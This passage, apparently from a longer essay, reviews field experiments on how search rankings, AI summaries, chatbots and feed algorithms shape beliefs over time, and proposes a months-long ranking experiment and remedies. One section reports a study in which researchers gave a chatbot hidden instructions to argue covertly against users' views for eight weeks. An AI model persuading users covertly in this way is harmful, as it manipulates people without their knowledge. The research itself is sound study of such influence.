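Audits can show that Ruth's results keep leaning the same way, but not how a year of such results affects her. A direct test would give people differently skewed search rankings for several months and measure their beliefs before and after. Nobody appears to have published one. Song and colleagues' 47-day test is the closest, but it varied relevance rather than viewpoint and didn't measure beliefs.

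Other researchers have run field experiments that change one part of people's ordinary internet use: the homepage, labels on search results, the search engine, AI summaries, chatbots or the social media feed. This evidence about rankings is indirect, but much of it covers weeks rather than a single sitting.

### A new homepage, or a label beside each link

For *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm election campaign. According to the University of Illinois, they asked a third to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to use the left-leaning HuffPost, while the rest changed nothing. Records of about 19 million web visits show that the changes in people's news reading lasted at least eight weeks. Their opinions hardly changed, but their trust in the media fell, and the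 researchers could still detect the drop nearly a year later.

This is the best field evidence that repeated exposure can change whom people trust without changing what they think about the issues. Whether the loss of trust was a harm depends on how much trust the media deserved. The study could also have missed small changes of opinion, because a simple comparison between groups of about 350 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), Guess calls the result "a classic nudge-like effect" of a default setting. But the participants had set the homepage themselves and knew whose site it was, whereas Ruth's rankings come from many sites and she doesn't know what the engine left out.

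A month may also be too short. Bryanov ran a two-week experiment with a news portal that matched people's politics, and says in PsyPost's *Study sheds light on how online news algorithms can skew your picture* (2020) that people probably need longer than that to form a news habit.

In May and June 2020, Aslett, Guess and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a shield beside links in search results and social feeds, green for reliable sources and red for unreliable ones (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). About three weeks later, 3,337 people answered a second survey, and 968 participants also shared their browsing records.

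The labels had no detectable average effect on which news sites people visited, whether they believed popular false claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter, or how much they trusted the media. The study could reliably detect effects as small as 0.065 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.089 on behaviour, so any average effect over those weeks was probably tiny. But more than 65% of the people with browsing records had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks beforehand, so there was little room for the labels to improve their choice of sites.

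Results differed for the tenth of people whose news was least reliable to begin with. Their average reliability score rose 5.4% while the labels were on, and 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version stopped working. That could mean they were gradually learning which sources to avoid. However, Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and it rests on fewer than 100 people, so it is only a hint that averages can hide a change among the people most at risk.

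### Two weeks with a different search engine

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues studied 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching on Google. They offered most of one group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users offered this switched. Using Bing raised people's opinion of its quality by 0.6 standard deviations, and 33% of those who had switched chose to keep it.

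Two weeks of ordinary use can therefore greatly change someone's judgement of a search engine. Many participants had hardly used Bing before and had probably underrated it, since 64% of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. Their change of judgement doesn't mean they came to trust Bing too much.

Another group got $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, with no instructions about what to do afterwards. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was still 46% two months later. Some preferred Bing, but 44% of the people who stayed with it said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. A small, arbitrary event can thus determine which engine someone uses for months, much like the single coin toss in system U.

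Allcott and colleagues also came close to the missing experiment. For some of the people they paid to use Bing, their browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on the first page. They rated the results as less relevant and the engine as worse, but the reversal cut Bing's share by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points. People evidently notice when the best results move to the bottom of the page. They would not have that clue if an engine reordered equally relevant pages to favour one side. The researchers also did not ask participants what they believed about the subjects they had searched for.

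### Searching with and without AI answers

Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026) used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from 374 people for two weeks in early 2026, while 396 others saw Google as usual. Google would have shown a summary for about 42% of their queries. On those queries, people clicked on an average of 0.61 outside links per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it wasn't. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026) found a similar pattern in the browsing records of 900 American adults. These adults clicked on an ordinary result on 15% of pages without a summary and 8% of pages with one, and they opened a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time.

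If rankings persuade people mainly through the pages they open, as the laboratory evidence suggests, then a summary should weaken the ranking's influence and replace it with the influence of one short text. Agarwal and Sen's experiment can't show whether that leaves people better or worse informed, because its final survey had no questions about participants' beliefs about the world. The survey covered trust in AI-generated information, comfort with AI tools, satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The two groups gave nearly the same answers.

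In the survey, over 95% of people in both groups also said they had noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure. Something that would have appeared on four in ten searches had been missing for two weeks, and almost nobody noticed. A missing perspective would presumably be at least as hard to notice.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment in which *The Washington Post* added AI answers above its site's search results for 10,922 of 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. Each answer cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The researchers report that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and gave readers more in common. This counts against the idea that AI answers always narrow what people read, but every article came from one newspaper, and the experiment measured reading rather than belief.

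Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, measured what 80 people learned about nutrition over eight days. They asked participants to study for at least ten minutes a day, half with ChatGPT and half with Google without its AI summaries. On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86.

The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069, which appears to be one-sided). Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished, so the study could reliably detect only a gap of about one standard deviation or more, nearly twice the gap it found. The people who finished also differed in education, with 71% of the Google group listing university or college as their level, compared with 43% of the ChatGPT group.

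The participants' diaries are more informative about how a narrower view might develop. ChatGPT users began with a narrow or personal question in 33% of their entries, compared with 4% for Google users. Google users mentioned judging a source's credibility in 31% of entries, while ChatGPT users never did. One ChatGPT user complained that it "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat", and only 21% of the ChatGPT group correctly answered a question comparing animal and plant protein, compared with 57% of the Google group. The researchers checked several questions, so this difference could be due to chance. But it is the only result in these experiments that connects a one-sided source to a gap in what people knew.

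### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The study closest to Ruth's year used a chatbot rather than a search engine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week with it. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

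By the end, this group had moved 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale) towards the chatbot's side compared with people who had used the ordinary version. Some of the ordinary version's users then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved them 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far.

The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. Only 3.4% of the slanted group's conversations mentioned it, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. The mentions were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

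Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the slanted argument was still only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have 1.87 slanted conversations on average, against 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect, though this is weak evidence against accumulation because only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks.

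Some results suggest that the effect fades. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. These people weren't randomly chosen, so the comparison is loose. In a separate test before the main experiment, the researchers told people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the influence kept fading at that rate, it would halve about every four weeks, although the margin of error is wide.

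A search engine has an advantage over this chatbot because Ruth raises the subject herself when she types "back pain treatment", and all ten results are about it. A skewed ranking would therefore reach her on every relevant search, and she might read whole pages instead of 54 words. Her exposure per search could be closer to that of the open conversation than the hidden one, although no page is written to change her mind in particular.

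People in the slanted group rated the chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it no less.

### Turning a feed's algorithm on and off

The longest experiments on ranking itself come from social media, where an algorithm orders the posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the person follows, newest first.

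The effect depended on which feed people had been using before. Among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 40.9% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect, even though an effect would have been easier to detect in this larger group.

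Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. Afterwards, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. Someone who then turns the algorithm off keeps seeing posts from those accounts. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers didn't measure.

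During the 2020 US election, one well-known study replaced Facebook's and Instagram's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. In another, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources, and this didn't make their attitudes less polarised (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Both studies changed the feeds of people who had already used the platforms for years. If the earlier exposure had already changed whom they followed and what they thought, three months of a changed feed might not undo that. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on opinion change, adds that Meta was using special measures against misinformation at the time, so the ordinary feed may have been less harmful than usual.

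YouTube's recommendations play a similar role to rankings. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the site and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In the main experiments, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, one version of the site recommended three videos on the same side and one on the other, while the other version recommended two of each. The slanted version changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure.

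Independent researchers can now rerank feeds for much longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and report that this reduced polarisation. Of the 9,386 people who enrolled from July to September 2024 and kept the extension for at least a week, 5,294 still had it on 10 January. A similar extension could presumably rerank search results for months, if researchers enrolled enough people to allow for similar dropout.

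### How search differs from a feed

Ruth searches because she wants to know something, and she may act on the answer that day, whereas social media users see political posts in their feeds without asking for them. She also has weaker opinions about vitamin D than most X users have about Donald Trump. Both differences suggest that skewed search results could change her mind more than a skewed feed would. This fits the laboratory studies, which found larger effects for unfamiliar candidates.

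But people don't search for the same subjects every day, the way they see them in their feeds. The people in Agarwal and Sen's control group made about 98 searches each in two weeks, or roughly 2,500 a year at that rate. Ruth's hundred health searches would be about 4% of her total, and only some of them concern her back. If influence halves every month, most of the effect of one search for back treatments could be gone before she searches for them again.

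Feeds also keep acting on a user's past choices, which search mostly doesn't do. On X, one click on "follow" kept a source in view for weeks. Ruth can't follow a clinic on a search engine, but she can stay with a default engine out of inertia, as many of Allcott and colleagues' participants did, or go straight to a website she found in an earlier search. The X experiment suggests that such lasting choices may matter more than the gradual build-up of each ranking's effect on opinion, but nobody has tested whether this is also true of search.

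### How much could the null results miss?

A finding of no effect means little unless readers know how large an effect the study could have detected. The last column of this table gives the effect size that each study had about an 80% chance of detecting. Aslett and colleagues published their figure, and the rest are rough calculations from sample sizes or standard errors. All effects are in standard deviations.

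| What changed | People | Length | Effect on beliefs, learning or trust | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan homepage | 1,037 | one month | little on opinions, lower trust in the media | about 0.2 |
| Credibility labels | 3,337 | three weeks | none detected | 0.065 |
| AI summaries hidden | 770 | two weeks | none detected on trust in AI information | about 0.2 |
| ChatGPT instead of Google | 35 | eight days | 0.55 lower test score, not significant | about 1 |
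| Slanted chatbot | 2,566 | eight weeks | 0.034 | about 0.05 |
| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | seven weeks | 0.12 | about 0.12 |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | seven weeks | 0.02, not significant | about 0.06 |

The larger studies are good evidence that a few weeks of mildly slanted exposure, or of exposure to unlabelled sources, doesn't transform the average person's political views. An effect too small to detect in three weeks could still become large in a year, depending on how much of it lasts. Suppose a skewed ranking shifted attitudes by 0.065 standard deviations in three weeks, which Aslett and colleagues would have had a fair chance of missing. If nothing faded and each week added the same amount, the shift would reach 1.1 standard deviations after a year, which is enormous. If the influence halved every four weeks, as in Velez and colleagues' test about social media,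 the shift would level off at about 0.16, less than half the effect of their one open conversation.

The second figure is more realistic, especially as later exposures tend to add less than the first. But 0.16 standard deviations across a whole population would still matter, and researchers would struggle to detect it. A draft of the YouTube paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), acknowledges that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size. Deeper attitudes may also take longer to change. The X experiment found no change in which party people supported, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

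Adding participants wouldn't solve every problem, because the control group in all of these experiments kept using ordinary search engines and platforms. If Google's results have given everyone the same mistaken idea, both groups hold it, and comparing them won't show that the results caused it.

The experiments mostly measured political attitudes, trust and satisfaction. None of the large ones measured which perspectives people had heard of, so harm to people's awareness of different views remains almost unstudied.

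## How could cumulative harm be measured and reduced?

The missing experiment would skew rankings for months, and the hard part would be separating what Ruth learns over that time from her reaction to the last page she read. Google's advertising researchers solved a version of this problem more than ten years ago.

### How Google measured what people learn from advertisements

People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why an ordinary experiment can't easily measure this learning. If Google shows one group more ads, that group's clicks change at once because the page is different, and this immediate effect is often much larger than the effect of learning. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with other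 changes to the system, so the researchers couldn't reliably subtract it.

They redesigned the experiment in three stages:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see the same ads, which shows whether the groups behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group sees the changed ads. Each browser stays in the same group throughout.
3. In the post-period, both groups see the same ads again. The pages are now identical, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people experienced during the treatment.

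This takes months to produce a result, so they added another group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally saw the ordinary ads, and showed it the changed ads for that day only. On any given day, this group saw the same pages as the long-term group, but had one day's experience instead of several weeks'. The difference between the two groups shows the learning as it happens.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, people's willingness to click levelled off at a new value, following a roughly exponential curve. Ruth's confidence behaves the same way in the model where part of each page's influence fades. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

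This is good evidence that people learn from months of search pages in ways a short experiment would miss. But the researchers measured clicks averaged over whole groups, and learning to skip a bad advertisement may be easier than learning to doubt a clinic. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, do expect the method to work for other kinds of learning.

Companies can run such comparisons for years. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes a "holdout group" that Facebook keeps out of all its tests to measure the combined effect of many changes. He used one such group for a nine-year experiment on advertising.

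### The same design for rankings

Systems U (one coin toss per person) and T (one per search) already contain most of the experiment. A browser extension could give some people U and others T, on topics where both groups of pages are accurate and relevant. One workable timetable would be:

| Stage | Rankings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | ordinary results for everyone | record starting beliefs and check that the groups are alike |
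| Months 2–7 | A first for some people, B first for others, a coin toss per search for the rest | let any effect build up |
| Months 8–10 | the same ranking for everyone | see what persists |

The researchers would have to adapt Google's daily group by counting searches instead of days, because Ruth might not search for anything about her back on the day she was chosen. They could take people from the coin-toss group, skew a single relevant search, and question them right afterwards. If the beliefs of people with six months of skewed results had shifted no more than those of people with one skewed search, the harm would not be additive.

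The extension would also keep a signed record for each person. As before, a search scores +0.30 with A first and −0.30 with B first. To allow for forgetting, researchers could keep a running total:

exposure after a search = (1 − share that fades) × exposure before it + score of that search

If nothing fades, thirty searches with A first give a total of 9. If a fifth of the total fades between searches, it levels off near 1.5. Researchers could try different rates of fading and see which total best predicts people's answers. The last three months would be the most informative, because nobody is shown any new skew then.

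Reordering results alone can't test the effect of leaving something out. To test that, the extension could add a patient's account to every list of results about back problems for a random half of the participants. If the other half finished the study unable to name anything such accounts discuss, that would be direct evidence of harm from a pattern across results, which most experiments have ignored.

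The surveys need some questions with known answers. The experiment in *Can You Tell Me?* used three medical questions that Cochrane reviews had settled, including whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps low back pain. According to the review, it doesn't. Researchers could first ask Ruth to list the treatments she knows, because a question that names a treatment also makes her aware of it. They could then ask how sure she is about traction and how much she trusts clinics and hospitals. Some participants should take only the final survey, in case the first one prompts people to look things up.

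### How many people would it take?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²

The effect is in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Effect to detect | People in each of two groups |
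|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.025 | 25,100 |

An effect of 0.05 is a sensible target, since eight weeks with the slanted chatbot moved people by only 0.034. Detecting an effect that small takes about 12,600 people who stay to the end. In Stray and colleagues' experiment with social media feeds, 56% of the people who had kept the extension for a week still had it in January. At that rate, researchers would have to enrol around 22,000 people.

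The persistence test needs even more participants. If half of a 0.05 effect fades in the first month after the treatment, researchers have to detect an effect of 0.025, which takes four times as many people. The sample also has to quadruple if participants do half their searching on phones that the extension doesn't cover, assuming the effect is proportional to exposure.

Adjusting for people's initial answers would cut the number of participants needed by about half if their answers at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7. Comparing people who always see A first with people who always see B first would reduce the number even more. If each tilt moves opinion by 0.05 in its own direction, the two groups end up 0.1 apart, and 1,570 people in each are enough. That comparison would show that rankings influence people, but researchers would still need the coin-toss group to measure how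 far each tilt moves opinion compared with balanced results.

A search company could easily get a sample of 12,600 people. Song and colleagues ran an experiment on 2.2 million users, giving half of them a worse ranking, and 12,600 is about 0.6% of that total. The company would only have to add a survey to an experiment like theirs.

### Consent and privacy

Researchers need a good reason to show people skewed results that they expect to be harmful. In medicine, random assignment is acceptable when specialists don't know which of two treatments is better, and researchers could use a similar rule to choose topics. They could include searches about when to operate on a bad back, but not about whether antibiotics cure colds, since specialists already know the answer. The extension should also not change the results of urgent searches, such as those about stroke symptoms.

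A gentler design would remove skew instead of adding it. Half the participants would keep their ordinary results, and the other half would get a broader mixture. Nobody would see worse results than usual, but the experiment could measure only the effect of the engine's existing skew. If that skew is mild, the study would need even more participants.

Full disclosure would spoil the measurement, because people who know which side a list favours respond to it differently. Researchers could tell participants that the extension will reorder their results for months and that some orders may favour one kind of source, and withhold only the direction. At the end, participants would learn the direction and receive the pages that had been pushed down. The post-period makes withholding the direction harder to justify, because it delays the explanation by up to three months, and someone might agree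 to an operation in the meantime. At a minimum, researchers should agree in advance on how far beliefs may drift from the evidence before they stop the experiment.

A year of searches can also reveal a pregnancy, a debt or an illness. The extension could label pages on Ruth's own computer and send the researchers only weekly totals for each topic. This would protect her privacy well, but nobody could relabel the pages later. If the researchers realised after the study that patients' accounts had been missing, they couldn't see this in the totals. A reasonable compromise would be to store the names of the websites she saw, for the chosen topics only.

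### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act could make some of this possible without an extension. Its strictest rules apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For years, these were only Google Search and Bing. ChatGPT joined them on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

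Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and independent auditors check the work. The list doesn't name cumulative epistemic harm, but a lasting skew in search results about elections or health could fall under several of the listed risks. The Act doesn't say which measures a company must use, so a company could rely entirely on scores for single queries.

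The annual assessments can measure change over time only if they follow the same users, or at least apply the same measure of skew, each year. It is unclear whether Google's or Bing's assessments do either. This should now be easier to check, because Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a public library they helped build that lets anyone search the companies' assessments and audits.

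Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data that companies don't publish, if they need it to study a systemic risk. The process opened in October 2025, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. In mid-September they still hadn't approved any, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

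Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work and meet strict security standards. They must apply separately for each company, and the Irish regulator usually decides. They must also name the data they want, which is difficult because the catalogues that companies must provide are still superficial, and outsiders know less about search engines' data than about social media data. Weller encourages researchers to consider data beyond what companies already offer. For studying cumulative harm, the most useful data would probably be the search results that the same anonymous users saw over many months, along with data from any long ranking experiments the company has already run.

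Google's competitors may get detailed search data before researchers do. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* covers a July 2026 Commission decision, under a separate competition law, that makes Google share search data with rival search engines and chatbots. Google's privacy method had removed almost every rare search, which would ruin a study of someone like Ruth, who never types the same thing twice. The Commission instead allowed much more detail and relied on contracts and audits to protect the data. That approach could work for researchers too.

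Data protection law makes cumulative harm harder to measure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's board of data protection authorities, recommend that companies reduce systemic risks partly by collecting less personal data. That protects users, but a company that keeps no long record of what each person saw can't measure how those results affected them.

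### Warnings, prompts and broader results

Remedies could change how people search or what the engine returns. Leung and Urminsky tested both kinds in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first showed how a query can preserve a belief. When people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, their existing beliefs predicted the slant of the query they wrote (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they already thought.

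The queries mattered because they changed the results. In one study, researchers told 346 Dutch students to search Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Afterwards, 52% of those who searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks. In a separate check, people who saw the same list of results ended up with similar beliefs, even though they thought the results were for different queries.

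Asking people to search again didn't help. Their final beliefs were tied to their original ones at least as closely as after a single search, though the study had only 130 participants. Asking people to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their minds worked better. Without this prompt, people who searched for caffeine's benefits rated it 1.67 points healthier, on a seven-point scale, than people who searched for its risks. When the researchers gave the prompt beforehand, the gap fell to 0.87.

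Leung and Urminsky then built a search engine that ignored the slant of the query. In the largest test, 770 people wrote a query about how age affects thinking. Some saw results for their own query, while others saw a mixture of positive and negative pages. The mixture made beliefs 0.6 points more positive, and people found it just as useful and relevant as results for their own query. In a test about caffeine, a list that alternated between results for the person's own query and results for a broad one also changed beliefs. A chatbot instructed to cover several perspectives changed beliefs about age.

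The researchers conclude that changing the algorithm works better than relying on users. That is plausible, but no study compared the two directly, and the prompt removed about half of the gap. They also didn't test whether the broader results made people's beliefs more accurate, so the change in belief may not be an improvement. The most encouraging finding is that users were just as satisfied with the broader lists. However, nDCG could still fall, because a relevance assessor might rate a page about caffeine's benefits as a poor match for "caffeine health risks".

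Teaching people to check sources has had less success. In *Can You Tell Me?*, 261 people answered a medical question using a search page with a deliberately wrong AI summary above the results. Some also had a chatbot that coached them to evaluate what they found. The coaching didn't significantly improve their answers, partly because people spent their time chatting instead of looking at other pages.

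Warnings about a specific list work better. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) asked 3,600 people from 39 countries to choose between two candidates for British prime minister. Without a warning, biased rankings produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 39.0%. A banner naming the favoured candidate reduced it to 22.1%, and a banner plus a label beside each result reduced it to 13.8%. If support had started out even, those figures would mean about 20, 11 and 7 switched votes per hundred people.

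People who noticed the bias without a warning were not protected. Their VMP was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for everyone else. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the one in 2015, but people who notice bias may differ from the rest in other ways. With the plain banner, people who noticed the bias shifted slightly less than the rest.

Alternating the results between the candidates removed the shift. This is to be expected, because a list that favours no candidate doesn't push people towards one. The result shows that removing the skew removes the harm, but the people who saw alternating results were not necessarily better informed.

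These warnings also applied to one list at a time, and a slight skew may not justify a warning on any single page. A search engine could instead tell Ruth that 27 of her last 30 searches about backs led mainly to clinics. Nobody appears to have tested cumulative warnings, and Ruth might ignore them after the first few.

### Balance on each page or over many searches?

An engine can split attention equally between two groups of pages within every list, or alternate which group is at the top from one list to the next. The table compares these options by using nDCG's discounts to calculate A's share of Ruth's attention when five A pages and five B pages are equally relevant.

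| Ordering | One search | Four searches | A hundred searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A pages first, every time | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| A, B, A, B and so on, every time | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| A coin toss decides which group goes first | 65% or 35% | anywhere from 35% to 65% | usually 47–53% |
| Alternating pages, with the leading group changing each time | 55% or 45% | 50% | 50% |

Simple alternation always puts A first, which leaves a small bias that never averages out. If Ruth opens only the first result, she reads only A's pages. The coin toss averages out over a hundred searches, but Ruth may look up her back only four times, and one in eight people who search four times would get the same group first every time. Each coin-toss list is also lopsided, which matters if the first search changes opinions most. Alternating the pages within each list and changing which group leads from search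 to search avoids both problems.

Equal attention lowers relevance by the same amount however an engine achieves it. In the earlier example where assessors graded A's pages higher than B's, the last option and the coin toss both average an nDCG of 0.94, but the last option's score varies less from search to search.

If the engine randomly shuffles equally relevant pages individually, nobody has to label them. Alternation works only for groups that someone has named, whereas shuffling gives every relevant page a chance to come first, including one from a perspective that no engineer has considered. If patients' accounts are a tenth of the relevant pages, they would come first in about a tenth of searches. An engine could shuffle by default and alternate on the few subjects where people have agreed on the labels.

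The search engine could also keep a running total of bias for each reader and order the next list to bring that total back towards zero, much as Biega and colleagues do for pages. This would require a profile of what Ruth has read. Under the EDPB's guidance on recommender systems, a company should stop profiling people who choose an option without profiling, so the total would be safest in her own browser.

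### When equal attention misleads

All of these remedies assume that equal attention is fair, but on many questions it isn't, and it can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. If half of Ruth's results about traction came from clinics that sell it, she would conclude that experts were divided, even though the Cochrane review found that traction doesn't help.

Suppose that of twenty independent and equally good studies, eighteen support a treatment and two oppose it, and that each should change the odds by a factor of 1.2. A reader who started at 50% and read all twenty should end up 95% confident that the treatment works. If a search engine instead shows ten pages for the treatment and ten against, and the reader weighs them equally, she stays at 50%. She is then far less confident than the evidence justifies, even though she hasn't come to believe anything false.

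Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Ludolph and others that treated balanced search results as potentially harmful. Half of the websites supported vaccination and half opposed it, in random order, and the researchers tested whether warnings could counteract the half that opposed it. General warnings about misleading information did little unless they came with clear facts.

The objection rules out an equal-time rule for every subject, but it is weaker in two kinds of case. In an election, no review can settle which candidate voters should choose, so equal time is a reasonable starting point. The objection also applies more to rival claims than to different kinds of source. A patient's account of living with back pain doesn't compete with a clinical trial, so Ruth can read both without thinking that the evidence is evenly split.

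For factual questions, fair exposure should follow the evidence, so someone has to assess that evidence. Systematic reviews can do this for many medical treatments, but they take years and don't cover everything Ruth searches for. A search company could make the judgement itself, as Google already does when it tells its quality raters to favour scientific consensus, but it would then set the standard for its own audit. A government that made the judgement would risk controlling what people read. Suspicion of such control is already strong. After the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, Republicans in the US House of Representatives published the decision as evidence of censorship (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

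A baseline would be easier to defend if an independent panel published it for each topic before anyone measured the rankings. Auditors could then report the skew under several baselines to show whether a finding depends on one of them. Where a question has a known answer, the long experiment could also help choose between baselines. There would be good reason to prefer a baseline proportional to the evidence if people who saw results in that proportion ended up more accurate about traction than people who saw an even split, and at least as aware of the alternatives.
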